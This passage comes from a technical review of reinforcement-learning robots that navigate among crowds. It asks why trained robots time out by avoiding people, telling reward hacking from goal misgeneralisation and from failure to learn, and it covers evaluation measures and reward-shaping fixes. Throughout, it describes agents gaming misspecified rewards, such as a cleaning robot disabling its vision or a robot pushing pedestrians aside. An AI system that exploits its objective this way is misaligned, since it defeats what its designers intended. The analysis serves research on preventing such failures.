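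### What the terms mean

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes reward hacking as an easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent. In one example, a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no messes, so it disables its vision. The paper classes reward hacking as an error in the objective, because maximising that objective would cause harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

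Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. They compare the reward the designer wrote, called the proxy, with a true reward that captures what the designer wants. The pair is "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. Suppose someone wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally, but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns 1, and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although their true values are 1 and 2.

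Almost any reward is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may include random choices, the only exceptions are pairs of rewards that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same return. We therefore learn little from knowing that a navigation reward is hackable, and need to ask whether a particular robot has hacked it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a policy as hacking a proxy if it earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The choice of base policy matters a lot for a robot among people. Suppose the designer values an arrival at 1 and a collision at −10, so a robot that avoids everyone and never arrives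 scores 0. That robot is hacking if the base policy always arrives, which scores 1, but not if the base policy arrives in 43% of its attempts and collides in the rest, which scores about −5.3 on average.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) say that a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in an environment unlike the one it trained in, while still acting as though it were pursuing some goal. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. An agent that just gets stuck has a capability failure instead. They also distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a badly specified reward, under which the unwanted behaviour scores highly.

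Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether the agent could do the task well after a little extra training. They exclude agents that break down or act at random.

The remaining possibility is that the robot failed to learn. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) offers a way to distinguish this from a flaw in the reward. It attributes a side effect to the reward if the side effect would still occur under the best possible policy for that reward. By the same logic, if the best policy for the robot's reward would reach the target and the trained robot doesn't, training is at fault.

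### Comparing the returns

Nobody has such an oracle for a crowded room, but a reasonably good goal-reaching policy can stand in for it. We can run this policy and the trained one in the same episodes and compare their average returns under the same reward. Knox and colleagues give similar but qualitative advice: when trained policies misbehave in a consistent way, designers should consider whether the reward explicitly encourages it.

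Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for arriving and −0.5 for a collision, with no discounting. The goal-reaching robot incurs a personal-space penalty that averages either 0.3 or 1 per episode, while the robot that avoids people incurs none.

| | Avoiding policy | Goal-reaching policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arrivals | 0% | 90% |
| Collisions | 2% | 10% |
| Timeouts | 98% | 0% |
| Return if the penalty averages 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.55 |
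| Return if the penalty averages 1 | −0.01 | −0.15 |

With the smaller penalty, the avoiding robot has failed to learn, because a policy that reaches the goal would have earned more reward. With the larger penalty, avoidance earns more reward than this way of crossing. The outcome rates are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which explanation applies.

A single goal-reaching policy with a higher return is enough to show that training missed something, but a lower return doesn't prove that the reward is at fault, because a more skilful goal-reaching policy might do better. In the last row, for example, a robot that crossed just as successfully but halved its personal-space penalty would have a return of 0.35, which would reverse the conclusion.

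The goal-reaching policy can come from any source, such as another algorithm or training under a different reward, as long as it is scored with the reward in question. The comparison also needs enough test episodes to detect the difference in return. In the example, the goal-reaching robot's return has a standard deviation of about 0.45 per episode, so 100 episodes give a standard error of about 0.045. That is small enough to detect the gaps in the table, but not a gap of 0.05.

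It also helps to compare the returns with and without the discount factor used in training. If avoidance has the higher return only with discounting, the algorithm may have worked well and the discount factor may be the problem.

Designers can make a related comparison before training. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write candidate rewards for crowd navigation, then checks them on a stored set of varied trajectories. It ranks the trajectories by success, then progress, then collisions, and measures how well this ranking agrees with one based on cumulative reward. Average agreement can be high even when a reward favours avoidance. If a reward puts an avoiding trajectory first instead of last but ranks the other 19 in the correct order, the rank correlation is still 0.71.

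### Which explanation fits each case?

The agent that Mani and colleagues trained on the island clearly failed to learn, since the reward favoured reaching the goal. The same is true of the DDPG runs in which a point always moved away from its reward.

A2C's timeouts in OpenSocInt also look like a failure to learn, because SAC reached the target under the same reward. But Sanchez and colleagues published no returns, so this isn't settled. If A2C's policy had the higher return, SAC would have missed the better-scoring policy and behaved well only because its learning was incomplete.

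Such luck may not last. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies, so better optimisation can suddenly change behaviour.

Pushing pedestrians aside is reward hacking. The robot earns more by driving straight through people who step aside than by taking a considerate detour, but a designer who wants people left undisturbed would prefer the detour. This reversal meets the formal definition of reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues might instead call it a negative side effect, their term for what happens when an objective ignores part of the environment. Either way, the objective is wrong, so a better learner would not fix the problem.

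Ballou and colleagues produced avoidance by changing the reward weights, and that case is harder to label. Their robot was apparently doing what the weights rewarded. Its avoidance would count as reward hacking only if the person who chose those weights still wanted the robot to reach its goal.

Timeouts under a large discomfort distance could be either reward hacking or a failure to learn. One way to find out would be to score the best policy that Pohland and colleagues trained, which used larger distances, under the fixed distance of 0.2 metres. A rough calculation shows how much the result would depend on discounting.

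That policy arrived in 87% of trials and collided in 11%. Without discounting, these outcomes give an average reward of 0.87 − 0.11 × 0.25, or about 0.84. At a discomfort distance of 0.2 metres, the penalty for one person is at most 0.025 per quarter-second step. The robot would have to spend more than eight seconds of every trial almost touching someone for avoidance to score higher. By this calculation, a robot that timed out had failed to learn.

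The answer changes if the discount factor is 0.9 at every step, which matches the researchers' description of their algorithm. If a crossing takes 14 seconds and collisions happen halfway, the same outcomes give a discounted return of only about 0.001 at the start. Spending two steps at half the discomfort distance from one person, midway through the crossing, is enough to make the return negative. Avoiding everyone would then score higher than this policy, so the reward and discounting together could explain the timeouts.

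### Why avoidance during training is not goal misgeneralisation

A2C's behaviour does not fit the definitions of goal misgeneralisation, which apply to a policy that did well in training and then met new conditions. The A2C robot was already timing out during training, and it never showed that it could reach the target reliably. The phrase "regardless of the goal" still makes its behaviour sound like goal misgeneralisation, and the robot did seem to be good at something other than its task.

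Shah and colleagues extend the idea to an agent that never stops learning. In a simulated forest, their agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it became better at chopping, it usually cleared the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Until then, chopping faster had always increased its reward. Dodging people may likewise have increased the A2C robot's reward early in training. Unlike the A2C robot, however, the tree-chopping agent had a period of doing its task well before its own success changed the conditions.

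A robot could show goal misgeneralisation if it trained in rooms where the target was always in the emptiest part. Heading for the target and heading away from people would then lead to the same place, just as heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level did in the video game. If the robot reached nearly every target in training but went to an empty corner when the target was in the middle of a crowd, it would meet the definition by Langosco and colleagues. If a little practice then taught it to reach targets in crowds, it would also meet the definition by Shah and colleagues.

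Short episodes could have a similar effect. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. A robot trained only in dense crowds might similarly keep dodging in a nearly empty room.

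In the closest observation from social navigation, some of Van Der Meer and colleagues' policies occasionally timed out when they moved from a dense stream of people to the round space. The timeouts suggest excessive caution rather than a different goal.

These explanations can overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer can specify a goal imperfectly and the agent can then also misgeneralise. For example, a robot that learned in training to push people aside could also head for the wrong place when someone moves the target.

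### When penalties make doing nothing the best policy

Research on side effects has found a similar problem outside social navigation. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the task reward for changes an agent makes to its environment, measured against a baseline such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. The penalty's weight has to be large enough to make the agent walk around a vase, but small enough that the agent will still break eggs to make an omelette.

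*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) shows what happens when the penalty's weight is too large. The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other, randomly generated goals. In the paper's small grid worlds, reaching the target earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any other goal. The scaled penalty for arriving therefore equals the weight λ, and the net reward is 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67. When λ is greater than 1, arriving loses points while doing nothing carries no penalty, so the agent never reaches the target. Even an agent that learned perfectly would behave this way, so the problem is in the reward.

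*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports that agents stopped in a much larger game. At a weight of 0.1, the agent earned 98% as much task reward as an ordinary PPO agent, with just over half the side effects. At 0.5 it became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely. These results alone don't show whether stopping was the best policy at those weights or just the one that training produced.

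Finding a good weight can be difficult. Lindner and colleagues warn that if a designer starts with a high weight and lowers it in fixed steps, the agent may go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Pohland and colleagues' discomfort distances had a similarly narrow useful range. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the agent a bonus for keeping future tasks possible, and choose the highest weight that still lets it complete its current task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises the original version of Turner and colleagues' method for offering no principled way to choose the weight, and instead adjusts the weight while the system runs.

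Turner and colleagues measure change relative to doing nothing, so an idle agent incurs no penalty by design. Staying idle is a less reliable way to avoid a personal-space penalty, because people may walk up to the robot.

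## How can a policy that only avoids people be told from a careful one?

A robot that keeps away from people can look excellent in a table of results. The figures below are invented and describe three policies, each tested in 100 episodes. Any collision ends the episode.

| | Careful | People-avoiding | Reckless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arrivals | 88% | 1% | 70% |
| Timeouts | 8% | 98% | 0% |
| Collisions | 4% | 1% | 30% |
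| Time within 0.5 metres of a person | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| Time almost stationary | 12% | 5% | 1% |
| Travel time on arrival, relative to the fastest possible | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The people-avoiding policy has the fewest collisions and spends the least time near people, so it would rank first in a paper that reported only those two measures. Its travel time is also shorter than the careful policy's, because it reached the goal only once, when the way happened to be clear.

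A policy that only avoids people has a low arrival rate, but that rate alone doesn't show how the other episodes ended. A robot that arrives 70% of the time might hit someone in the other 30%, or it might give up. Readers therefore need the rates of arrival, collision and giving up. The number of collisions per arrival also helps. It is about 0.05 for the careful policy, 0.43 for the reckless one and 1 for the people-avoiding one, which ranks last. However, this ratio is unreliable when arrivals are as rare as they are for the people-avoiding policy.

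### What each measure misses

*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* uses *safe success* as its main measure, the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal without touching anyone. This measure matters most in simulators where an episode continues after a collision. A policy that only avoids people scores close to zero. But safe success doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. With 21 people in the arena, ORCA and the learned method LSTM-RL both scored 74.8%. The researchers had to measure freezing separately to find that ORCA froze more as the crowd grew.

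The *timeout rate* depends on the time limit, which was 30 seconds in the tests by Pohland and colleagues and 50 seconds in the example of the five walkers. It also counts a robot that stops half a metre from its goal the same as one that never set off. Recording the final distance to the goal would distinguish the two. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, by Francis, Pérez-D’Arpino and colleagues, lists a related measure called "failure to progress", which counts the times a robot goes for a set period without getting closer to its goal. If that period is too short, a robot that waits for a gap will fail as well.

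The *freezing rate* in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* is the share of time steps in which the robot's speed is below a low threshold. It doesn't detect robots that keep moving without getting anywhere, like the agent on the island that went back and forth between a few squares. In the invented table, the careful robot has the highest freezing rate because it stops to let people pass.

Measures of personal space often give the share of time the robot spends too close to someone. A robot can improve this score by idling. If it spends two seconds too close to people during a 20-second crossing, it scores 10%, but if it first waits in a corner for 30 seconds, it scores 4% for the same crossing.

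*Relative travel time* compares the robot's time with the fastest possible. In the tests by Pohland and colleagues, ORCA had the best average, 1.09, but collided in 31% of trials. Because the average includes only trials in which the robot arrives, it tends to leave out the hardest ones. "Success weighted by path length" avoids this by counting every failure as zero, so the people-avoiding policy in the table could score at most 0.01. An arrival by a route 25% longer than the shortest counts as 0.8. Like safe success, this measure doesn't show whether the robot failed by colliding or by timing out.

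*Averages over the hardest cases* show problems that ordinary averages hide. Pohland and colleagues report separate averages for the worst 10% and 5% of trials. Across all trials, the original SARL policy spent an average of 17% of its time in people's personal space, compared with 10.8% for their best policy. In the worst 10%, the figures were 47.6% and 31.3%. But a policy that only avoids people would probably do well on this measure even in its worst trials. An average over the worst 5% of 100 trials also rests on only five trials.

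*Results for each training run* matter because an average can hide differences between runs, as it may have done for TD3 in OpenSocInt. Five runs may also be too few to show an occasional failure. If one training run in ten ends in a policy that only avoids people, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot that runs out of time among people has not necessarily ignored its goal. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot stops in a crowd because its planner predicts where people will go and finds no safe path between them. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, note that the robot may also dither, for example by swinging between two directions.

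One cause is uncertainty. Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. The robot and the people are discs with a radius of 0.3 metres, and the people's centres are 1.6 metres apart. The robot needs 1.2 metres between those centres, so it can pass with 0.2 metres to spare on each side. If the planner's uncertainty about each person's sideways position grows by 0.1 metres per second, its predictions leave no spare room after two seconds. In a crowd, the regions where people might be can overlap until they block every route.

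Fan and colleagues report an argument from earlier research that a robot's planner can fail even with perfect predictions of where people will go. If two people walk only one metre apart, the planner may find no way between them. In practice, each person would probably move ten centimetres aside, which is just enough to let the robot through. A planner that doesn't expect this cooperation will stop or take a long detour. The earlier researchers concluded that the planner needs a model of how people and the robot cooperate to avoid each other.

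The frozen robot's planner keeps searching for a path to its target, and the robot will set off when one opens. A robot that has learned only to avoid people won't head for its target even when the way is clear, except perhaps by chance.

But the two problems can have a common source, because a robot trained among people who ignore it doesn't learn to expect cooperation either. Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues (2025) warn in *Social robot navigation* that such simulations lead to overly conservative behaviour. So a learned policy could head for its target but stop whenever people are close, much like a frozen planner.

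Real robots can also time out because they get lost. Fan and colleagues point out that a dense crowd can hide the landmarks a robot uses to work out where it is.

### Four tests of behaviour

Testers can learn more about the cause of a timeout by changing one thing in the scene and watching what the robot does. The table gives the expected results for four kinds of policy.

| Change | Careful | Freezing | People-avoiding | Reckless |
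|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the target | Heads for the new place | Heads for the new place until blocked | Path hardly changes | Heads for the new place |
| Remove the people | Arrives | Arrives | Still times out | Arrives |
| Make the people stand still | Goes around them | Arrives if it finds a wide enough gap | Keeps away and times out | Arrives or hits someone |
| Lengthen the time limit | Most timeouts become arrivals | Arrives if the crowd thins out | Still times out | Little change |

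**Moving the target** is the most direct test of whether the robot is pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues did something similar when they moved the coin in a video game. The version proposed here for social navigation is to replay exactly the same crowd with the target in a different place, which is possible if the simulated people ignore the robot. Because some policies choose actions at random, the tester should run each version several times and check whether the paths differ more between targets than between repeats with the same target. The tester should also compare the early part of each path, since a robot might set off towards the target and then retreat to the same corner every time.

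A decoy would help testers interpret occasional arrivals at the target, like those of the DDPG robot in OpenSocInt. The tester marks a spot the same size as the target and a similar distance from the start, then counts how often the robot passes through it. If the robot reaches the real target no more often than the decoy, its arrivals are probably accidental.

**Removing the people** shows whether the robot can reach the target when it has nobody to avoid. Alyassi and colleagues included a version of this test in their benchmark of classical and learned planners, using a scene with narrow spaces and obstacles but no people. None of the planners collided. The learned planners were faster overall than the classical ones, but some timed out more often. Timeouts can therefore have causes other than people, such as difficulty with tight spaces.

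Their scene had a different layout from the crowded ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of people. A cleaner test would keep the room, start and target the same and remove only the people. Even then, an empty room may confuse a policy that has always trained in a crowd. Alyassi and colleagues gave some of their planners a learned substitute for the missing input about people. Removing people one at a time would show whether timeouts fall steadily or the robot fails only when the room is empty. If the A2C robot in OpenSocInt reached its target in an empty room, the claim that it avoided people "regardless of the goal" would be wrong.

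**Making people stand still** removes any benefit from waiting for a gap to open. Pohland and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot among real people, some of whom stood still or stopped walking, whereas the people in training had always kept moving. Their best policy treated the standing and stopping people as unpredictable and kept farther from them than the original SARL policy did. The researchers don't give arrival or timeout rates for these trials, so we can't tell whether the extra caution made the robot fail more often.

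In this test, a robot that has only encountered moving people might wait indefinitely for someone to step aside, and so look like one that only avoids people even if it was pursuing its target. Francis and colleagues list a harder version, "Robot Crowding", in which stationary people surround the robot and it has to find a way out.

**Lengthening the time limit** helps distinguish a careful robot that needs more time from one that only avoids people. Suppose a careful robot needs 14 seconds to cross a room, and a safe gap opens at random about once every 30 seconds. With a 50-second limit, it must find a gap within 36 seconds and will time out in about 30% of episodes. With a 200-second limit, that falls to about 0.2%. A robot that only avoids people would still time out in nearly every episode, although one that wanders might occasionally reach the target by accident.

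This test is also a proposal, and it needs a crowd that keeps moving. If the simulated people stop once they have crossed the room, a longer time limit also makes the scene easier for the robot. One scenario that Pohland and colleagues used avoids this by giving each person a new random destination whenever they reach their current one.

### Warning signs during training

Testing the policy at intervals during training can reveal whether it is only learning to avoid people. The warning sign is that arrivals and collisions both fall while timeouts rise, as Sanchez and colleagues found with A2C. A graph of collisions alone would have shown improvement for both A2C and SAC.

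The average return can also be misleading. In the earlier example of a beginner that arrives in 20% of its attempts, switching to pure avoidance raises the return from −0.2 to 0, so the graph of returns would rise even as the robot stopped heading for its goal. Choosing which saved version of a policy to keep by its collision rate is also risky, because the version with the fewest collisions may be the one that no longer heads for the goal.

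A single bad test is weak evidence, because a 20-episode test has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the true arrival rate is 50%. Some of the robots in OpenSocInt also had temporary rises in timeouts. A decline in arrivals over several tests is more worrying, especially if it appears in the same run each time. Using the same scenes for every test would reduce the noise, since a policy could no longer look worse just because it was tested on harder scenes.

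The robot's average final distance to the target and the length of its episodes are also easy to record and could give an earlier signal. If the distance stops falling, the robot may be giving up on the target, even if it still arrives in some easy scenes. If episodes keep getting longer but arrivals don't increase, it is probably learning to avoid collisions rather than to cross. Neither signal is conclusive, because a robot that learns to dodge before it learns to cross would show the same pattern for a while.

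### What guidelines recommend and what papers report

In their 2025 guidelines, Francis and colleagues define a socially navigating robot as one that achieves its own navigation goals without making things worse for those around it. A policy that only avoids people fails by that definition, however considerate it seems, because it doesn't reach its goals. In their example of a robot and a person approaching head-on, the robot fails if it hits the person or doesn't leave the area before time runs out.

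They recommend reporting as many standard measures as feasible, including success, collisions, timeouts, failure to progress and time spent stalled. They also recommend stating the thresholds used and showing how results are distributed, for example with histograms, because an average can be misleading. These reports would reveal most policies that only avoid people, without any special test.

The guidelines also recommend comparing results with a deliberately poor policy, such as driving straight towards the target and stopping at obstacles. A robot that never moves would be another useful comparison. If it scores as well as a trained policy on some measure, a good score on that measure is not evidence that the trained policy can move carefully among people.

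In practice, papers report their results much less consistently. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers that proposed navigation algorithms, all published between January 2020 and July 2025. Only 53 gave numerical comparisons with other groups' algorithms, and 15 gave no numerical results on navigation. Of the 69 papers that used any measure, 36 did not explain their choice of measures.

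The four most common social measures were the minimum distance to people, the time or distance the robot travelled without entering their personal space, a penalty for entering it, and the estimated risk of collision. A robot could do well on all four by staying out of the way. The most common non-social measures were success, travel time, collisions and path length. A policy that only avoids people would do badly on success, but the problem could go unnoticed in a paper that doesn't report it.

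In their review, Chhetri and colleagues list timeouts and freezing among 33 measures but do not say how many papers used them. Few of the papers that Kabir and Mysorewala surveyed reported timeout rates. Readers can calculate a missing timeout rate by subtracting the success and collision rates from 100%, but only if the paper reports both and a collision ends the episode. If the robot can bump into someone and still reach its goal, the same episode may count as both a success and a collision.

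Claims of better performance also often rest on narrow comparisons. Chhetri and colleagues found 26 papers that claimed their algorithm outperformed those it was compared with. In 22 of them, the comparison used at most two measures or at most two algorithms.

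## Which changes to the reward and the training bring the goal back?

The remedy for timeouts depends on their cause. If the reward favours avoiding people over reaching the target, the designer has to change it so that a policy that reaches the target scores highest. If the reward already favours reaching the target, the designer can keep it and make a good policy easier to find. Few experiments start with a people-avoiding policy and repair it. In the closest example, Flögel and colleagues added a velocity term, and successful runs rose from one in 15 to all 15. Most other evidence comes from robots that were trained with some change and reached their targets, often with no comparison robot trained without it.

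### Progress rewards

A progress reward guides the robot before it first reaches the goal. It also reduces the net penalty for failed attempts, which matters most early in training. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a progress reward to train a robot with PPO. Their simulator replays the movements of people filmed in walking-tour videos, and the target is about 15 metres away. The robot gets 5 for arriving, −5 for a collision and 0.5 for each metre it moves closer to the target, and it loses 0.01 at every step.

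The table shows undiscounted returns calculated from these weights for a robot that arrives after 122 steps (the average), one that collides halfway, and one that stands still until the 180-step limit.

| Outcome | Without the progress reward | With it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arrival | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Collision halfway | −5.6 | −1.9 |
| Standing still | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Break-even success probability | 0.41 | about 0 |

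With the progress reward, a robot that always collides halfway scores about as well as one that never moves, so an untrained robot scores little worse by trying to reach the goal. The progress reward makes even more difference at the discount factor Wang and colleagues used, 0.99 per step, where the break-even probability of success is 0.59 without the reward and below zero with it.

On videos from cities it had not trained on, their robot reached the target in 92.6% of episodes, hit a pedestrian in 3.7% and timed out in 1.8%. They didn't train a version without the progress reward, so we don't know how much that reward contributed to this result.

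Progress rewards can also teach a robot to go back and forth. Anas, Ong and Malik (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk*, give their robot 1 point for every step that brings it closer to the target, but subtract nothing when it moves away. A robot that alternates between stepping forward and stepping back would earn a point every two steps, so after 400 steps it would have 200 points, as many as it gets for arriving. The robot also gets a similar point for turning towards the target, which makes it easier to collect points without arriving.

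To prevent such loops, Anas and colleagues subtract 2 points at every step. The two progress terms together add back at most 2, so the robot can earn a positive total only by reaching the target or one of the waypoints along the way. Each waypoint adds 200 points, and the researchers observed that the waypoints made training faster and the paths more efficient. In tests among 20 moving obstacles, the robot reached its target in every run. Its training episodes had ended only on arrival or collision, so it could not wait for time to run out.

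Subtracting points for moving away from the goal is a more direct solution. If the robot gains k for each metre towards the goal and loses k for each metre back, a round trip adds up to zero. But discounting leaves a small net gain, because the robot gains the points before it loses them. Under the reward that Wang and colleagues used, walking one metre towards the goal in ten steps and back in another ten would add about 0.05. Their step penalty subtracts 0.18 over those 20 steps, so the round trip reduces the robot's total reward.

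### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that removes this profit completely. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the target. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over T steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

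[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the sum does not depend on which states the robot passes through in between. A robot that leaves a state and returns to it n steps later receives (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), the same as if it had stood still for n steps.

If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, it adds the same discounted total, −Φ(s₀), to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. For a target 10 metres away, that total is 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stands still receives 0.1 per step, but this doesn't favour idling, because a robot that heads for the target receives the same discounted total sooner.

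Potential-based shaping can help a robot that has failed to learn. But because of this guarantee, if the rest of the reward makes avoiding people the best policy, shaping won't change that.

In practice, the conditions for the guarantee often don't hold. Suppose an episode times out after 200 steps with the robot still 10 metres from the target, and the program doesn't set the potential to zero. The last term of the sum is then 0.99²⁰⁰ × (−10), or about −1.3, compared with zero for a robot at the target. The shaping therefore mildly penalises ending far from the target. The algorithm printed in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* works this way, since it calculates the final potential like any other.

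The guarantee also assumes that the robot observes the complete state. The same researchers point out that their robot doesn't, while their potential uses the simulator's full state. They therefore treat the shaping as an aid to training with no formal guarantee, and the robot doesn't need the potential afterward.

*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of rewarding a four-legged robot for being close to its target, as opposed to getting closer to it. The tests took place on difficult ground, without people. When the robot received the reward at every step, it couldn't reliably get around high obstacles. When it received the reward only in the last second of the episode, it got around obstacles 0.85 metres long in at least 95% of attempts. According to the paper, the continuous reward penalizes slowing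 down or leaving the shortest path. A robot that has to go around a group of people could run into the same problem.

### Penalties for running out of time

A timeout penalty lowers the return from avoiding people and so lowers the break-even probability. In *TASC*, the timeout penalty is as large as the collision penalty. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* uses more graded penalties: 50 for actively running into a pedestrian, 30 for hitting an obstacle, 9 for a timeout and 3.5 for a passive contact. The robot trained with PPO timed out in 0.7% of tests and actively collided in 3.3%. Every robot in the study trained with the timeout penalty, so the tests don't show what difference it made.

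Discounting can make such a penalty almost negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty of 9 after 500 steps counts as only 0.06 at the start of the episode. A small penalty at every step counts from the first step.

*Robot in a China Shop* (Bian, Mendez and Hadfield, 2021) combined a penalty for each step with a large penalty for exceeding the time limit to train a robot to navigate empty rooms using camera images. The researchers set the limit partly to deter reward hacking. The robot reached the target in 99.5% of simulated episodes. Collisions didn't end an episode, so the other 0.5% must have timed out.

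An older type of network, trained in one room at a time, needed 9 to 24 steps in the room where it was trained. In the other rooms it nearly always ran to about 200 steps, which appears to have been the limit. A timeout penalty gives a robot a reason to learn during training, but it can't help in a place where the robot doesn't know what to do.

Designers can also penalize waiting. The robot that Rudin and colleagues trained had six seconds to reach its target, and it lost points for effort whenever it walked. Discounting made later penalties count for less, so the robot waited until the last moment and then ran. The researchers added a penalty of 1 for every step the robot spent moving slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target.

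Among people, this penalty would also apply to a careful robot waiting for a gap, and a robot that avoids people could escape it by walking in circles. Rudin and colleagues don't report how often the robot failed to reach the goal with and without the penalty.

### Does the type of reward matter?

Brito, Everett and colleagues (2021), in *Where to go next*, compared three rewards and reported collisions and timeouts separately. Their learned policy recommends a nearby subgoal, and a conventional planner computes collision-free motion towards it for the next two seconds. All three rewards gave 3 for arrival and −10 for a collision. The sparse reward added nothing else, the progress reward added 0.01 for each metre closer to the goal, and the time reward subtracted 0.01 per step. They tested the policies in 200 random scenarios with 6, 8 or 10 other moving agents.

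| Reward | Collisions with 6 / 8 / 10 agents | Timeouts with 6 / 8 / 10 agents | Time to goal with 10 agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse | 0 / 0 / 1% | 0 / 1 / 1% | 8.5 s |
| Progress | 1 / 3 / 1% | 1 / 0 / 0% | 9.0 s |
| Time | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 8.1 s |

The time reward did best, but the differences are small, and none of the three rewards led to avoidance. The experiment isn't a strong test of progress rewards, because the one it used added up to only about 0.14 over a 14-metre trip, compared with 3 for arriving.

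The low timeout rate under the sparse reward is more surprising. Without discounting, this reward's break-even probability is 10/13, or 0.77, which is higher than for most published rewards. A robot trained from scratch should have learned to stay away from people, but this one started by imitating the planner, which heads straight for the goal. On its own, the planner failed in 13 to 22% of episodes with mixed crowds, so it succeeded in at least 78%, just above the break-even probability.

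### Making personal space less expensive

If personal-space penalties add up to more than the arrival reward is worth, the designer has to reduce them or change how they accumulate. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* does both. It includes personal space in the potential:

Φ = −w · (distance to target) − η · (cost of being close to people)

Here w is a weight, and η is a factor that gets smaller as more people come near the robot.

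An ordinary penalty of 0.05 per step would take 0.4 from a robot that spends eight steps close to someone. If the same penalty is part of the potential, the robot loses points when it enters the person's space and gets them back when it leaves. The discounted total is zero, so passing people can never cancel the arrival reward. But the penalty then only guides learning, and a perfectly trained robot would have no reason to leave people more room than it needs to avoid collisions.

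The researchers compared the full method with two simpler versions. The table shows the average rate of safe success over five runs.

| People | Shaping scaled by density | Shaping without scaling | No shaping |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 11 | 96.2% | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| 15 | 94.8% | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| 19 | 93.6% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| 21 | 86.4% | 80.4% | 79.6% |

The shaping made little difference at the crowd sizes used in training, which went up to 16 people. With 21 people, the full method's lead over no shaping is about twice its standard error, and its lead over unscaled shaping is slightly less than twice its standard error. Five runs are too few to be sure of either lead.

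The full method froze less than 1% of the time and reached its goal in more than 98% of episodes, with or without contact, so it timed out in less than 2%. In most of its failures with 21 people, therefore, the robot reached the goal but bumped into someone on the way. The researchers compared the three versions only by safe success, so the results show that safety improved in dense crowds but not whether the shaping reduced freezing.

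Pohland and colleagues instead reserved the largest discomfort distances for the people who moved most unpredictably, so the robot could still pass close to the others. When they added this reward to a robot that already estimated unpredictability, timeouts fell from 5% to 2%, a difference of only three trials.

A practical drawback of the method is that the robot must watch people for a while to judge how predictable they are. Pohland and colleagues also note that keeping a greater distance works less well in tight spaces and suggest that the robot could change its speed instead.

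Wang and colleagues tested an ordinary personal-space penalty, which took up to 0.1 off the reward for each step the robot spent within 1.2 metres of a pedestrian. Success fell from 91.4% to 85.0%, and pedestrian collisions rose from 4.4% to 11.5%. Timeouts, calculated by subtraction, fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. The robot also spent more time close to people, 0.42 seconds per episode, up from 0.19.

So the penalty didn't make this robot too cautious, and was probably too small to do so. Four steps near people would reduce the reward by at most 0.4, while arriving gave a return of about 11. The robot also hadn't learned the behavior the penalty was meant to encourage, which suggests a problem in training. Wang and colleagues give confidence intervals for the test episodes, but these don't cover differences between training runs, so another run might have gone better.

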